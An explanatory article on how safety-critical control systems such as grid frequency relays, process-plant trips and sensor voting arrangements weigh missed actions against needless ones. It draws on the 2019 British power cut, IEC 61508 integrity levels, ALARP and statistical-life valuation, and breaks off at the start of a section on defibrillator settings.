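# Harm-benefit trade-offs in safety-critical automated control systems

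## What these systems are and who does the weighing

A safety-critical automated control system controls a physical process in which a wrong or missing action can injure people or cut them off from something they depend on. Such systems balance power grids, warn pilots of possible collisions, dose insulin and shut down chemical plants. Engineers class most of them as operational technology, a term that the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, uses for programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. In many of these systems, acting does some harm and not acting risks more. There is seldom time to consult anyone, so people decide in advance which harm to risk and build that decision into the equipment.

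The British power cut of 9 August 2019 is a fairly simple case. At 16:52 lightning struck a high-voltage line in Cambridgeshire, and soon afterwards a gas-fired power station, an offshore wind farm and many small generators lost some or all of their output. The official review, the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), puts the loss at 2,000 megawatts (MW) or more, when the grid had backup for about 1,000 MW. When generation falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 hertz (Hz), and if it drops far enough the whole grid can collapse. At 48.8 Hz, relays across England and Wales opened circuit breakers and disconnected more than a million customers, who accounted for about 900 MW of demand. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that this happened within 80 seconds of the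 lightning. The frequency recovered within minutes, and every customer had power again within 45 minutes. National Grid ESO, which then ran the system, described the trade-off as turning off 5% of the supply to protect the other 95%, although the distribution companies later put the share they had disconnected at 4%.

Relays triggered the disconnection automatically, without an order from a control room. The distribution companies, regional firms that carry power to homes, had installed the relays because the Grid Code, Britain's technical rulebook, requires them to. The settings dated from April 2007.

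### The parts, and what "safe" means for each of them

Each of these systems has a sensor that takes a measurement, a controller that applies a rule to it, and an actuator that changes the physical world. In the British case, the relay measures frequency and compares it with 48.8 Hz, and the circuit breaker is the actuator. Real installations have a few more parts. NERC's *MIDAS In Depth Training* (2021), course material from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, lists relays, devices that sense voltage and current, a direct-current supply and control circuitry. Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, describes that circuitry as extending to the trip coils, which release the breakers.

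A grid has two kinds of automation, normal control and protection. Normal control runs all the time. The operator keeps the frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz by dispatching generators and by paying some of them, along with batteries and large users, to adjust their power automatically. Those services cost more than £270 million in 2018/19. A protection system is separate equipment that detects a dangerous condition and forces a preset response, called a trip, which is usually a shutdown or a disconnection. The frequency relays belong to protection and go years at a time without tripping. The committee's review found only one comparable coincidence of generator losses in the previous 25 years, in May 2008.

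A trip normally puts equipment into a safe state, such as "stopped" or "switched off", in which engineers consider it harmless. Whether it is harmless depends on how much of the surrounding system one includes. The steam turbine at Little Barford power station tripped on 9 August because two readings of its shaft speed disagreed. Stopping is the safe state for a turbine that may be spinning too fast, but it made things worse for a grid already short of power. An oil refinery also shut down safely that afternoon when its protection system detected the falling frequency, and it took several weeks to return to full operation. The grid as a whole has no safe state because switching it off causes the harm everyone wants to avoid, so the best its designers could do was arrange for part of it to be switched off.

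The design scope of a system is the set of situations for which its designers specified and tested its behaviour. For the frequency relays, that is a grid with too little generation. The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had a different cause. Voltage rose too high, generators disconnected in response, and their loss helped push the voltage higher still. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, records that automatic load shedding (disconnecting customers to keep the rest of the grid running) activated in both countries. It could not stop the blackout because it was designed to correct a shortage of generation, and the underlying problem was overvoltage.

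### Three ways to go wrong

A protection system can fail to act when there is real danger (a missed action) or act when there is none (a needless action). Engineers also call needless actions spurious trips, nuisance alerts or false activations. NERC counts both kinds of error, and acting too late, as "misoperations".

In 2024 a protection system failed to trip a generator during a fault at 345,000 volts, because of a mistake staff had left behind after working on the system. This missed action was the case that stood out in the *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, another of the American regional bodies. It scored 0.94 on an index of risk to the grid, where the region aims for a typical score under 0.6, because the fault could have wrecked the generator. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common category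 of reported misoperation. That fits an industry that would rather trip than not, though it may also be partly because real faults are rare, while a relay can trip wrongly on any day.

A relay that trips whenever a single measurement passes a limit can't eliminate both missed dangers and needless trips if dangerous and harmless events give overlapping readings. Dangerous events tend to give higher readings, but any limit within the overlap leaves some of them below it and some harmless events above it. With the same sensor and rule, engineers can adjust only the limit. Lowering it catches more dangerous events but also trips on more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse.

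The small generators of 9 August are an example of this. Each must have protection that shuts it down if it becomes "islanded", meaning that its part of the network has lost its connection to the main grid. One common method is to measure how fast the frequency changes and disconnect the generator if the rate exceeds 0.125 Hz per second. Both an island and the entire national grid after a large loss of generation can produce a change that fast, and this measurement does not distinguish the two. On the day, this protection disconnected between 350 and 430 MW of generators that were not islanded, which deepened the shortage. The committee's review correctly classed the protection as having worked as intended, but the disconnections were unnecessary. British rules had already begun to move larger generators to less sensitive settings. The drawback, at least in principle, is that the protection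 will now more often fail to detect a real island whose frequency drifts slowly.

Better equipment can shrink the overlap. ReliabilityFirst recommends replacing old communication links with fibre optics where feasible, because fibre has made protection faster and more precise. Plain mistakes are another exception to the trade-off, since correcting them can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. A Scottish distribution company cut off 22 MW on 9 August at 48.8 Hz because someone had entered the wrong setting. The code did not require it to act until 48.5 Hz, and the company has since corrected the setting. In ReliabilityFirst's region, human error in settings, logic, design or site work accounted for 39% of misoperations from 2020 to 2024, and equipment for 44%, with the rest unexplained or miscellaneous. Yearly misoperations there fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. These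 totals combine missed and needless actions, so we cannot tell from them whether both fell, but such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that every reduction in one causes an equal increase in the other.

Induced harm is harm that the system's intervention causes and that would not have happened otherwise. It can follow from a needless action. Two types of commuter train near London had power converters that tripped when the grid frequency reached 49.0 Hz, and according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened on August 9th*, some trains stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop. They blocked main routes for hours, and the rail operators cancelled 371 services outright. A correct action can also induce harm. The relays that helped save the grid also disconnected two hospitals and Newcastle airport, which had to use their own generators.

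Sometimes the intervention works against its own purpose. The system operator's simulations suggest that about 550 MW of small generators went offline on 9 August, most likely because they were on the same circuits as the customers the relays disconnected. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the Spanish government's report on the Iberian blackout raised the possibility that load shedding had contributed to the problem. The likely reason is that disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines and, as ENTSO-E's panel explains, a lightly loaded line runs at a higher voltage.

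### Who does the weighing

The relay that cut off a hospital had no information about hospitals. The Grid Code does not require distribution companies to shield essential services, and they have only limited discretion because the layout of the wires largely determines which customers lose power together. People had done the weighing earlier, and some of it concerned money. The operator held about 1,000 MW of backup because the rules required it to cover the largest single source on the system, and covering 2,000 MW would have added to everyone's bills. After the event, the committee asked for a study of the costs and benefits of holding more backup.

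Designers and regulators store judgements of this kind in five places:

- A risk target is a number for how often a given harm may happen.
- A trip setting is the measured value at which protection acts, such as 48.8 Hz.
- A priority order ranks commands, so that one always overrides another when they conflict.
- A cost function gives each outcome or action a number, and the controller picks the action with the lowest expected total.
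- A safety filter passes a controller's command through unless the command would breach a safety limit, and then changes or replaces it.

None of this treats the machine as a moral agent, meaning something that could have reasons for its actions and answer for them. If a relay cuts off the wrong town, whoever wrote the rule or entered the setting has to answer for whether that was justified. Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) suggests that people can hold a robot causally responsible and then repair it, and the Scottish company's correction of its relay fits that description.

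James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, also supplied the usual vocabulary for such machines. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine, for example, has no concept of honesty but pays out the right sum because it is programmed to. Moor puts autopilots in the same class in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as ordinary adults, can do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and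 free will.

By these definitions, the frequency relay is an implicit ethical agent. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the everyday example of a kettle with a circuit-breaker that turns it off when it draws too much current. The grid relay differs from this mainly in scale.

The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is less firm than the names suggest. Moor conceded in 2007 that it may sometimes be a matter of degree. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest. They classify it as explicit because its program represents maximising happiness as the right thing to do. A grid controller that counted customers and disconnected the fewest would do almost the same arithmetic, but engineers would call it a cost function. It seems odd for the moral status of a calculation to depend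 on how its designers label the total. Moor thought that aiming only for implicit ethical agents was settling for too little, though he had increasingly autonomous robots in mind, not relays.

### Can designers foresee every situation?

If a machine cannot weigh harms for itself, its safety depends on how well people foresaw the circumstances it would face. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues name two traditional ways to make this foresight manageable. One is to use the machine only in a strictly controlled environment, as with automated trains and factory robot arms. The other is to severely limit its ability to affect its surroundings, as with robotic floor cleaners. They worry that many of the old solutions no longer apply to driverless cars, care robots and surgical systems, which need real physical capabilities and often share space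 with people.

Grid protection fits neither strategy well. Its environment includes lightning, and its one action can black out a million customers. It is manageable because designers made it respond to a single measurement, the grid's frequency. Any large shortage of generation lowers the frequency, whatever the cause, so they did not need to foresee that a wind farm and a gas turbine would fail on the same afternoon.

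In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach says that for simple applications, designers and engineers can anticipate every situation a system will meet and program suitable responses. He adds that the values they program are largely their own or their employers'. He thinks a machine likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate will need some method of explicitly evaluating courses of action. He names power grids among the computer-controlled systems most likely at the time to harm numbers of people, but does not say whether a grid counts as a simple application.

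Equipment can work as specified and still face a situation outside its design scope, as happened in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. It does not readily follow that a machine in that position needs to evaluate its own options. ENTSO-E's panel judged that the remedies for the blackout were already technically feasible. It recommended modernising the automatic defence plans to handle fast voltage changes, which would amount to a wider set of preset responses.

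## Setting how much risk is acceptable

Even with a wider set of preset responses, people must still decide which dangers deserve a response and how reliable each response has to be. Engineers do this at the design stage, starting from a judgement about how much harm is tolerable and working out the permitted failure rate for a piece of equipment. The main international standard is IEC 61508, which covers safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. Chemical plants and refineries are the simplest examples, because stopping the process usually makes them safe.

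### From a hazard to a failure rate

Setting an acceptable level of risk starts with a list of hazards. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its own staff, defines a hazard as something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of how bad the harm would be.

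In separate guidance on control systems, HSE describes the next steps. Engineers identify the hazards and what could trigger each one. They estimate how often each event would happen and how severe it would be, then compare that risk with what they consider tolerable. The difference is the risk reduction the plant needs, which they divide among several kinds of protection. A relief valve and a wall around a storage tank might each provide part of it, and an automatic safety function would provide the rest. This function is a preset action against a particular hazard, such as closing an inlet valve when the pressure gets too high.

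IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Some functions, such as a car's airbag or a refinery's emergency shutdown, normally have to act less than once a year. For these, the level depends on the probability that the function fails when a real danger calls on it. Brazendale, an HSE engineer who described a draft of the standard for the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, gives the bands:

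| Level | Probability of failure when called on |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the relief valve fails to release it 1 time in 100. That leaves 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 dangerous events a year. The company has decided that it can tolerate 5 in a million a year, or one in 200,000 years. The formula for the rest comes from Lundteigen and Rausand (2018), in *Chapter 1. Introduction*, lecture slides on safety-critical systems:

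frequency of the hazardous event = probability that the function fails when called on × how often something calls on it

The automatic trip's probability of failure on demand must therefore be at most 0.000005 ÷ 0.001 = 0.005, or 5 failures in 1,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 2.

The answer depends heavily on which other protections the engineers count. One candidate is an operator who responds to an alarm. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system the operator will typically fail to take the right action 1 time in 10, and that exceptional care might improve this to 1 in 100. With the typical figure, the same vessel gives three different requirements:

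| Other protection counted | Dangerous events left, per year | Trip may fail at most | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5 in 100,000 | SIL 4 |
| Relief valve | 0.001 | 5 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| Relief valve and operator | 0.0001 | 5 in 100 | SIL 1 |

A safety function can have a low safety integrity level (SIL) even when the hazard is severe, because the engineers may be relying on other safeguards to deal with it.

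Multiplying the probabilities works only if the protections fail independently. Suppose the relief valve and the trip's pressure sensor connect to the vessel through the same pipe, and residue blocks that pipe in 1 of every 1,000 overpressures. Both protections fail together when the pipe is blocked. With 0.1 overpressures a year, blockages alone cause 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 dangerous events a year, twenty times the target. A second sensor on the same pipe would not help. HSE therefore asks designers to consider physical separation and different technologies, and to look for shared power supplies and shared maintenance staff.

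Somebody has to choose the figure of 5 in a million, because the arithmetic does not produce it. They weigh the harms when they make that choice. HSE notes that most major companies have internal standards for how much risk reduction to demand.

A SIL also limits only failures to act when needed, not needless trips. Brazendale lists designs that the draft standard accepted for SIL 2, and their average time to a needless trip ranges from under a year to more than 1,200 years. That may not matter much if a needless trip only reduces the owner's production. But Lundteigen and Rausand ask whether it is always safe to stop a train or turn off an aircraft's engine, and it clearly isn't. When a trip can cause harm, designers have to list it as a hazard with its own tolerable frequency, or the procedure will ignore that harm.

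### As low as reasonably practicable

British law generally requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even when they already meet a numerical target. The Court of Appeal defined the test in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a precaution only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

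Britain's Health and Safety Executive tells its staff that keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is different from balancing costs and benefits. Under an ordinary cost-benefit rule, a company would adopt a safety measure only if its benefits were worth more than its cost. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so it may have to pay for measures that cost more than their benefits are worth. For example, £1 million would be grossly disproportionate for sparing five employees bruised knees, but not for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

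For the cases in between, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses a disproportion factor. If the cost divided by the benefit exceeds this factor, the company can consider the measure not worth doing. HSE doesn't set a fixed value for the factor, but it should be higher for greater risks.

The checklist's example is a chemical plant with an expected life of 25 years and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At 2003 prices HSE values a prevented death at £1,336,800, so removing the risk of these deaths is worth

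20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684.

The injuries bring the total to £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely here, although the company would have to justify using a smaller one. At a factor of 10, it might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The sum is this small, even with 20 lives at stake, because there is only about a 1 in 4,000 chance that the explosion will happen during the life of the plant.

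HSE inspectors decide most cases by comparing a site with recognised good practice, without using cost-benefit analysis. A company can't use cost-benefit analysis to defend poor engineering, or to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. ORR, the British rail regulator, tells duty holders to judge the cost of a precaution for the individual piece of equipment and not for the whole fleet, so owning many machines doesn't justify leaving a precaution out.

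HSE lets a company count only the costs of a safety measure that the company bears itself, including lost production, and not costs to the public. This rule makes sense at a chemical plant, where the owner bears most of the cost of a shutdown, but it would fit a power grid badly. When operators disconnect customers to protect the grid, the customers bear most of the cost, so planners need a separate price for the lost supply, called the value of lost load.

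### The value of a statistical life

Economists call a figure like the £1,336,800 the value of a statistical life, and British officials call it the value of a prevented fatality. It is the price of a small reduction in risk, added up over many people. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. If a safety measure reduces the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death a year on average. At the American value, that reduction in risk is worth $142 a year per person.

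These figures come from people's willingness to pay for safety. OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes how researchers measure it, either by asking people in surveys or by inferring it from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. The American value was $9.1 million in 2012. The department raises it in line with prices and real incomes, so it has grown partly because Americans have become richer.

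In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for appraising its own spending, refers officials to the value of a prevented fatality in the Department for Transport's regularly updated *TAG data book* (2018). For effects on health, officials use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) gives the official value as £70,000 per QALY at 2020/21 prices, but reports that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000. This gap suggests that the numbers are policy choices for different purposes rather than measurements of the same thing.

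The value also depends greatly on the method used to measure it. The London Economic reported on an academic study that called the British value, then around £1.8 million, invalid and proposed a method that would raise it to £8.59 million. If every value in HSE's example rose in the same proportion, the company might have to spend about £440,000 to prevent the explosion instead of £93,000.

### Objections and replies

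Many people object that money and lives have no common measure. HSE partly agrees, and likens comparing them to weighing apples against pears. The Treasury replies that the monetary figure "is not the value of a life" but of a small change in the risk of death, and that leaving it out would in effect value safety at zero. Any budget implies some price for safety, even if nobody states it.

This is a good reply to people who want to leave the number out of an appraisal, but it does not show that the number reflects everything of value. The Regulatory Policy Committee concedes that dignity and independence are hard to quantify. The Treasury also says that the figure is not for emergencies or rescues, presumably because the people in danger are then identifiable. Designers who work only with tolerable frequencies still face the problem, even though those frequencies include no monetary value.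 Moving from 5 in a million to 1 in a million would prevent some deaths and cost some money, so a designer who stops at 5 accepts more deaths in return for a lower cost.

A second complaint is that totals don't show who bears the risk. A plant that exposes each of 1,000 workers to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year has the same expected number of deaths, 0.01 a year, as one that exposes a single worker to a 1 in 100 chance. A calculation based on the total therefore treats them alike. Yet each of the 1,000 workers faces roughly the fatal accident risk that HSE gives as the upper bound for British workers in general, while the single worker's risk is a thousand times higher.

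Regulators address this by limiting the risk to any individual. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out these tolerability limits, and under HSE's checklist, cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk. The second plant would have to protect its worker better or stop the activity, even if the spending brought a poor return.

A limit of this kind protects the person worst off, but it has nothing to say about fairness among people below it. Some of them may carry a risk from which only others benefit. For this the Treasury asks for a separate analysis of which groups bear the costs, benefits and risks. It also lets officials give more weight to money gained or lost by poorer households, with the formula

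weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5. Such weights account for differences in income much better than differences in danger. Deaths don't need an income weight, because the value of a prevented fatality is a population average, the same for rich and poor.

The most damaging objection to the method seems to be that the frequencies of rare events are guesses. No chemical plant has run for 100,000 years, so nobody has observed the explosion rate in HSE's example. HSE accepts that these inputs are uncertain, sometimes by a factor of three or more, and expects companies to test how far their conclusions depend on them. It also puts the burden of that uncertainty on the company. In the example, a £200,000 measure would cost about 22 times its benefit, which is a little over twice the factor of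 10. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, and the plant's owner had not already used the most cautious values, HSE would not find the case for rejecting the measure compelling.

The overpressure example does poorly on the same test. If the dangerous pressure arises three times as often as the engineers thought, the trip must fail no more than 1.7 times in 1,000, which is still SIL 2. If the relief valve is also three times as likely to fail, the limit falls to about 0.6 in 1,000, and the company needs SIL 3. A trip built to the original limit would then let through nine times the tolerable number of accidents.

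Some of these inputs are more than guesses, though. A company with ten similar vessels should see about one overpressure a year, and it can test its relief valves, so it can correct those estimates fairly quickly. But nobody can directly check the final figure of 5 in a million. It comes from multiplying the estimates together, which is valid only if the protections fail independently.

### Hazards that nobody listed

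The procedure is inadequate when the list of hazards is incomplete. Under HSE's guidance, engineers derive the safety functions from the hazards they have identified, so a hazard that nobody identified has no tolerable frequency and no safety function. The risk target covers only the listed hazards, even if the company presents it as a target for the whole plant.

More reliable equipment barely reduces the risk from hazards the analysis missed. Suppose the overpressure trip exactly meets its target of 5 accidents in a million years, but the plant also has an unlisted hazard, such as an unexpected reaction between two chemicals, that causes 100 accidents in a million years. The true total is 105. Upgrading the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 4 would remove at most 5 of those, but the recorded calculation would show an enormous improvement because it leaves out the unlisted hazard.

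Brazendale's distinction between random and systematic failures explains why. Random failures come from wear and tear, and duplicate equipment guards against them because two copies seldom break at once. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, such as leaving out a hazard, or in the design, and every copy shares them. Engineers sometimes build the second copy with different technology, but Brazendale reports some suggestion that this may not work for software, because most of the mistakes are in the specification.

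Designers can rely less on a list of foreseen causes by measuring an effect that many causes share, as the grid's frequency relays do. Similarly, a relief valve opens under high pressure whether or not anyone foresaw the reaction that caused the pressure. But someone still has to choose which effect to measure, and frequency was the wrong choice in the Iberian blackout.

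## Deciding when to trip: thresholds and voting sensors

After choosing what to measure, designers must decide which reading should cause a trip. Any setting trades missed trips against needless ones, so the choice depends on how bad each would be. Decision theory gives a short formula for this choice. Sensors also break, so designers usually install several and let them vote.

### The threshold rule

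Suppose the evidence gives a probability p that the danger is real. Let C_needless be the cost of tripping when there is no danger, and C_missed the cost of doing nothing when there is. If correct decisions cost nothing, then on average

cost of tripping = (1 − p) × C_needless

cost of not tripping = p × C_missed

The general principle, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for programs that classify things, is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Tripping costs less when p × C_missed is greater than (1 − p) × C_needless. Solving for p gives the rule:

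trip when p > C_needless ÷ (C_needless + C_missed)

If a missed danger is 999 times as bad as a needless trip, the system should trip once the probability of danger reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 999) = 0.001. Right at that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 trips would be needless, so a long record of needless trips doesn't by itself prove that the setting is wrong.

The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so designers can use it without putting a price on a life, provided they can say how many needless trips they would accept to avoid one missed danger. If a correct trip also does harm, as load shedding does, C_missed should be the harm the trip prevents minus the harm it causes.

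Because a relay can't calculate p, its designers have to convert the threshold into a sensor reading beforehand, which requires knowing how common the danger is. Suppose a pressure vessel is in danger 1 time in 100,000, and a certain reading is 100 times as likely when the vessel is in danger as when it isn't. A vessel with this reading has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in danger. If failing to trip when there is danger does 999 times as much harm as tripping needlessly, the trip should be set at this reading. If the danger were ten times rarer, the same reading would mean only a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the setting should be higher even though neither harm has changed.

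Before deciding whether to trip, a protection system can often gather more information by waiting for more readings or consulting another sensor. Physicians face a similar choice when they can order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this choice instead of one. A physician withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats at once when it is above the upper one, and orders a test in between. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

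### Letting sensors vote

A sensor can fail silently, giving no signal when there is danger, or it can signal danger when there is none. With two sensors, designers can let either one cause a trip (one-out-of-two) or require both to signal danger (two-out-of-two). A two-out-of-three arrangement trips when any two sensors signal danger.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give simplified formulas for the probability that such a group fails when a real danger calls on it. They assume identical sensors that fail independently and that staff test at the same time. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, supplies the matching formulas for needless trips, shown here without shared failures:

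| Arrangement | Probability of failure when called on | Needless trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | λτ ÷ 2 | s |
| One-out-of-two | (λτ)² ÷ 3 | 2s |
| Two-out-of-two | λτ | 2s²r |
| Two-out-of-three | (λτ)² | 6s²r |
| Two-out-of-four | (λτ)³ | 12s²r |

Here λ is the rate at which a sensor fails silently, τ is the time between tests, s is the rate at which a sensor gives false signals, and r is the average time to repair a sensor.

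Suppose a single sensor fails silently once per million hours (λ), and staff test it every 8,760 hours, or once a year (τ). The chance that it fails within a given year is λτ = 0.00876. On average, a failure happens halfway through the year and goes unnoticed until the next test, so the chance that the sensor is not working at a random moment is half that, or 0.00438.

A one-out-of-two group misses a danger only if both sensors are dead. Averaged over the year, the probability is (λτ)² ÷ 3, or about 26 in a million. A two-out-of-three group misses a danger if any two sensors are dead. Three sensors make three pairs, so the probability is three times as high, about 77 in a million. A two-out-of-two group is more likely to miss a danger than a single sensor because either sensor's failure disables it.

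The order changes for needless trips. A one-out-of-two group trips whenever either sensor gives a false signal, so it has twice as many needless trips as a single sensor. A two-out-of-two group trips needlessly only if one sensor gives a false signal and the other does too before anyone repairs the first, which is very unlikely. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, conclude that among groups that any one sensor can trip, the safer ones have more needless trips.

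Two-out-of-three voting fails on demand less often than a single sensor and also causes fewer needless trips, but it requires buying and maintaining two more sensors. *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems* (Torres-Echeverria, 2009) therefore treats design as a search with three objectives: few failures on demand, few needless trips and a low lifetime cost.

Better voting among the sensors has limited value if the rest of the safety function is weak. The function also needs a logic unit and a device such as a valve to carry out the trip, and Lundteigen and Rausand add the failure probabilities of the three parts. If a single valve fails 4,000 times in a million demands, reducing sensor failures from 77 to 26 per million barely changes the total.

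### Failures that sensors share

The discussion so far has assumed that the sensors fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several of them together, as the blocked pipe did in the overpressure example. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, separate the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor, which is the shared feature that exposes all the components to that cause. In the overpressure example, the residue in the pipe is a root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor.

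The simplest way to include these failures is to assume that a fixed share of all sensor failures, β, affects every sensor in the group. These shared failures act like one extra sensor that the whole group depends on, and they add βλτ ÷ 2 to the probability of failure. If β is 5%, this is 0.05 × 0.00876 ÷ 2 = 0.000219, or 219 in a million, whatever the voting arrangement.

The next table shows the formulas' results with and without this 5% share. The results for needless trips are based on the assumptions that each sensor also gives one false signal per million hours and that a repair takes a day.

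| Arrangement | Failures per million demands, none shared | Same, 5% shared | Years between needless trips, none shared | Same, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 4,380 | 4,380 | 114 | 114 |
| One-out-of-two | 26 | 242 | 57 | 57 |
| Two-out-of-two | 8,760 | 8,760 | 2.4 million | 2,300 |
| Two-out-of-three | 77 | 288 | 790,000 | 2,300 |
| Two-out-of-four | 0.7 | 220 | 400,000 | 2,300 |

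Shared failures account for about 90% of the missed dangers in the one-out-of-two group, 76% in two-out-of-three and nearly all in two-out-of-four. If all failures were independent, two-out-of-four would be almost forty times as reliable as one-out-of-two. With 5% of failures shared, it is about 10% more reliable, and the sensors in a one-out-of-two group drop from the SIL 4 range to the SIL 3 range.

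A designer who wants to improve a one-out-of-two group should therefore look at what the sensors share before buying more of them. Cutting the fraction of failures that are shared from 5% to 1% would reduce missed dangers from 242 to about 69 per million demands, while adding two more sensors of the same kind would reduce them only to 220.

The weak point of this calculation is the assumed 5%. IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating the share, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that it may not suit needless trips, because these can have different causes. For example, a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing in an emergency, but it can't make the valve close needlessly.

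Voting also does little about false signals that come from outside the sensors. A flame detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or respond to a real flame from a welding torch. Three identical detectors facing the same way will probably all do so. A different kind of sensor, such as a heat sensor, is more likely to help.

Sensors that fail together are thus one case where this method is inadequate. Voting relies on agreement between sensors as evidence about the plant, but sensors that share a fault can agree regardless of the plant's condition. The small British generators that disconnected together on 9 August 2019 shared a rule rather than a fault, but the effect was much the same.

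### Reactors, and why a needless trip is a hazard

Nuclear reactors have protection systems that stop the chain reaction, usually by dropping control rods into the core. These systems commonly use two-out-of-four voting. The table suggests that the fourth sensor adds little when some failures are shared, and its main advantage is probably in maintenance.

Technicians need to test and repair sensors while the reactor is running. If they take one out of a two-out-of-four group, the other three can work as two-out-of-three, which still tolerates one dead sensor or one false signal. If they take one out of a two-out-of-three group, they must either require both remaining sensors to agree, so that one dead sensor disables the protection, or let either one cause a trip, so that one false signal shuts down the reactor.

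Repairs can cause more missed trips than hidden failures do. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a one-out-of-two group with the failure rate used above and a repair that lasts a month. If staff disconnect both sensors during the repair and keep the plant running, the repair adds about 1,460 missed trips per million demands, compared with 26 from hidden failures. If they disconnect only the faulty sensor, it adds about 37.

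Avoiding needless reactor trips is worth the effort because tripping a large reactor removes roughly 1,000 MW of supply, about as much as Britain's entire backup on the day of the 2019 power cut. Shutting down and restarting also stresses heavy metal parts by changing their temperature. Lundteigen and Rausand list such stress and a higher risk of accidents during start-up among the reasons to worry about needless trips in any industry. Some needless actions are immediately dangerous, such as an airbag inflating in normal driving or an automated car braking for nothing.

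IEC 61508 nevertheless classes faults that cause needless trips as "safe failures", because they put the equipment into its safe state. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook extract, remarks that there is nothing safe about a nuisance trip. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, partly corrects this by requiring designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of needless trips for each safety function. Ye points out, however, that it gives no formulas for calculating that rate.

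Needless trips can also lead to missed actions. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Suppose they bypass the one-out-of-two group, the most sensitive arrangement, for 1% of the time, or less than four days a year. That adds about 10,000 failures per million demands to the 242 in the table, so the plant would be safer with a single sensor that was never bypassed.

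### What happened when defibrillators waited longer

The best measurements of needless action come from medicine. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device in the chest that detects dangerously fast heart rhythms and delivers either a burst of small electrical pulses, called antitachycardia pacing, or a strong shock to stop them. Its main criterion for tripping is a heart rate that stays above a set limit for a set time, which less dangerous rhythms can also meet.

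Physicians used to prefer low rate thresholds and short waits before treatment. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death, and they accepted more inappropriate shocks to get it. In the threshold rule, this corresponds to a very high C_missed.

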